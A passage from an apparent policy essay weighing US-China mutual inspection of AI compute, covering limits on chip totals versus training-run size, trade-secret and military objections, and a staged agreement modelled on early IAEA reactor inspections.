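Mutual inspection would cover about 90 per cent of cluster performance and the companies most likely to build dangerous models. It would let each power slow down without simply trusting the other to do the same, which neither can do now. It would also be easier to justify to other countries, because the two powers would be accepting the rules they asked others to follow.

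The two sides would have to settle whether to limit the total number of chips or the size of each training run. By Gomes's figures, the United States has about five times China's cluster performance. A freeze on totals would make that ratio permanent, and Chinese officials would object to it as Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan. A ceiling on training runs would bind both countries equally, but American officials who want to stay ahead would object because the United States could no longer use its larger clusters to train larger models.

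Companies in both countries would fear for their trade secrets, and the armed forces would not want the other country's inspectors near computers they might use. Power meters that take infrequent readings would worry them less than visits with full access. Even so, neither government has publicly proposed any form of mutual inspection.

### Starting small and adding inspections

A staged agreement would begin with steps that expose little. The two governments could use the incident channel, compare tests, and agree on how to count chips and operations. Each could then open one civil data centre it chooses to a small international team. They would add other countries and more of their own sites later.

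The United States did something like this when it volunteered four reactors for inspection in 1962, which gave the IAEA's inspectors practice. But a government that picks the site will pick one where it has nothing to hide, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from the first visits about whether it was keeping an agreement.

The greater risk is that the powers never go further. The Soviet Union took 22 years to move from supporting inspection of other countries to opening a few of its own civil plants. There is much less time with AI, because the largest training runs have been growing so fast. A staged agreement would therefore need to set dates for the later stages at the outset, or a trigger for them, such as a training run above a set size. Without either, other countries would have good reason to think they were in effect accepting the first design.

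Officials who oppose mutual inspection would object to those dates, because the dates would turn a harmless first step into a commitment. Both governments could accept the early steps more easily if they were free to stop, but each would then have less reason to believe that the other would continue. A possible compromise is to let either side leave at each stage, but make it give up what it had gained, such as licences for more chips or access to the other's test results.

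Of the three designs, this one has the most support, but only for its first steps. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, and Bessent expects them to compare tests. They have not announced a shared count of chips, a volunteered data centre or a date for the first visit.
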